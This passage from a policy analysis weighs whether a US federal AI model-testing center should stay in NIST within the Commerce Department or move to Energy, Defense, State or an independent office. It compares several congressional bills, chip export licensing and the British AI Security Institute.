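| Romney-Reed bill | Expired, January 2025 | New office in Commerce | No vote; sets customer checks for sellers | Could supply evidence for the Secretary's recommendations |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | In Senate committee | Energy | None in the text | Energy Secretary can propose a change, but Congress must approve it |

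Moving the testers to the Department of Energy could have an advantage that the last row omits. Energy, unlike NIST, has the right to review license applications and appeal decisions on them. Testers there would still have to persuade the colleagues who handle those reviews.

In the hypothetical sale of 20,000 chips, BIS learned of the center's finding only through a chance phone call, and the Energy Department sent no recommendation. If the testers had worked at Energy, the department might have used their result to recommend denial, and it could have appealed the Operating Committee chair's approval of the sale.

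Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, Defense or State, two people familiar with talks in the House science committee told Transformer. Those are the three departments with the right to review license applications, so moving the center there from Commerce, which issues the licenses, could bring it closer to a formal say in chip exports. The move wouldn't help with is-informed letters, which BIS can send without consulting any of the three.

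### Arguments for staying in Commerce

Supporters of keeping the center in NIST emphasize voluntary cooperation with industry. Cantwell says the Senate bill would bring private and government experts together to develop voluntary standards, and Obernolte expects the center to lead development of AI standards for different industries, as MeriTalk reported. Companies have less reason to hide a model's flaws from an office that can't punish them for those flaws.

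However, companies trust the center because it lacks regulatory power, and Congress could preserve that in any department. Sharing a department with BIS may even have become a disadvantage. Since the June order, a developer that shows the center a dangerous model knows that the Secretary who oversees the testers can also restrict its exports. The House bill's protection for shared information addresses this fear more directly than the center's location does.

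NIST's experience is another reason to keep the center there. Its scientists know how to design measurements that different laboratories can repeat, and how to tell a real difference between two scores from chance. Most AI benchmarks would benefit from that expertise. The House bill would have the center work with NIST's laboratories on testing standards.

The center could use NIST's methods without belonging to NIST. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have it work with NIST's laboratories from outside the institute. NIST and the Energy Department signed a memorandum on AI testing in 2024, so cooperation between departments is possible, though a busy laboratory will usually help its own staff first.

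For export controls, the most relevant argument for keeping the center in the Commerce Department is that it and BIS share a Secretary, who can order them to cooperate. If the center moved to another department, a request for advice might take weeks of negotiation over staff time and access to confidential files.

This advantage depends on what the Secretary wants, as Lutnick's reported stalling on remote access to chips suggests. The two bills that would keep the center in NIST do little to make it permanent. The House bill requires the director to consult several departments and the intelligence agencies, but it does not name BIS. Adding BIS would be a very small change, and the requirement would survive a change of Secretary.

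### Arguments for leaving

Lawmakers who want to move the center out of the Commerce Department worry about the department's purpose. Transformer quotes the department's mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", which can conflict with testing whether a profitable product is dangerous.

Other departments also have conflicts of interest. Transformer counts the Energy Department's supercomputing agreement with AI companies as an advantage, but the agreement would also make the department a partner of the companies whose models it tested. The Defense Department buys AI models and has fought with Anthropic over how it may use them. A bad test result could hurt a favored supplier of either department.

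Moving the center also wouldn't remove its duty to serve competition with China. The House bill requires an annual report to Congress that compares American and foreign AI capabilities, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft adds adoption rates and infrastructure to the comparison. The center would keep these duties in a new department unless Congress changed them.

Transformer also argues that the center has too little authority, because neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to listen to it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the publication that the center could do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more" with the House bill's extra money. He sees growing interest in a more consistent system after the government's response to Anthropic's models. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the policy research group American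 Action Forum, also cites that episode as an example of the uncertainty companies and governments face without a clear law.

Moving the center wouldn't solve this by itself. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would be powerful because companies would have to take part, and Congress could impose the same requirement while leaving the testers at NIST. Writing the center into law would help even without new powers, because it would make the center harder to abolish and might make it easier to hire people who want a stable job.

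The best reason to move the center may be access to secrets. The Energy Department has national security expertise, including on nuclear weapons, which the center lacks. A tester who doesn't know how a weapon is made can't easily judge whether a model's instructions for making it would work. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would use this expertise in classified tests.

The center can already get some of what a move would provide through the TRAINS taskforce, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. The House bill would put classified evaluations into law without moving any staff. If the center worked mainly in secret, outsiders could check fewer of its results. That is probably worth accepting for decisions on nuclear or biological risks, but the public evaluations of Chinese models are useful partly because other people can repeat them.

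### A separate regulator with power over computing

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the Romney-Reed approach. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, he called the bill the first at the federal level to provide "robust oversight" of the most advanced AI systems. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the new office proposed in the bill would work with companies to protect their models from misuse by foreign adversaries.

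An office that both tests models and oversees computing power could combine facts that different agencies hold today. It would know how capable a developer's last model was, what chips the developer had bought and how large a data center it was building. It could then estimate, before training began, what the next model might do. Congress would also know whom to blame if nobody acted on a warning.

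Putting testing and licensing in one office creates a different risk, however. If the office approved a large chip sale and its own tests later showed that the buyer had built a dangerous model, publishing the result would reveal the office's mistake. Testers at a separate agency would have less reason to hide the result. Developers might also share less with an office that could use the information to delay their products.

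Independence from politics would be even harder to achieve. The Romney-Reed office would have been separate from NIST and BIS, but it would still have been in the Commerce Department, with a head appointed by the President. Congress could instead create an agency outside any department. But Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that Supreme Court decisions have weakened such agencies. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the President's power to dismiss members of an independent commission.

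Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do most of the testing. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors and assign them to developers, so a company couldn't choose an auditor it expected to be lenient. Companies that joined would pay fees to fund the system. It would protect the tests from industry pressure better than the current arrangement, in which developers choose their outside evaluators. But it wouldn't give the testers more influence over chips, since none of the proposal's four main recommendations concerns hardware or export controls.

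### The British comparison

People who want a stronger center often take the British AI Security Institute as their model. Comparisons by ABC News and Transformer imply that the institute's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

By this measure, the House bill would raise the center's budget to about a quarter of the institute's, while the Obernolte-Trahan draft would put it slightly above the institute's. The institute has more than three times as many staff as the center and nearly twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on salaries or the large amounts of computing power that testing requires.

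Like the center, the institute has no direct regulatory power. According to Transformer, it still seems to have more influence than the center because its findings feed into regulation and it works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Its leaders' government connections and its published findings probably help too.

The institute probably does not owe this influence to its place in the government. Britain set it up in its department for science and technology, which also promotes the technology industry, so its position is closer to the center's in Commerce than to one in an intelligence agency or an independent regulator. Money, connections and permission to publish better explain the influence, and the center could have all three without leaving NIST.

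The comparison with the British institute has limits. A prime minister with a majority in Parliament can usually change an agency's powers faster than an American president can get a bill through Congress. The evidence of the institute's influence is also about model testing and cybersecurity, not export licenses, so matching its budget might not give the center a say in licensing.

OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test their systems even though it belongs to a foreign government that can't restrict their exports from the United States. Developers will evidently cooperate with a capable tester that has no connection to BIS. Moving the center out of Commerce might disrupt its work for a while, but the center would probably keep its access to their models.
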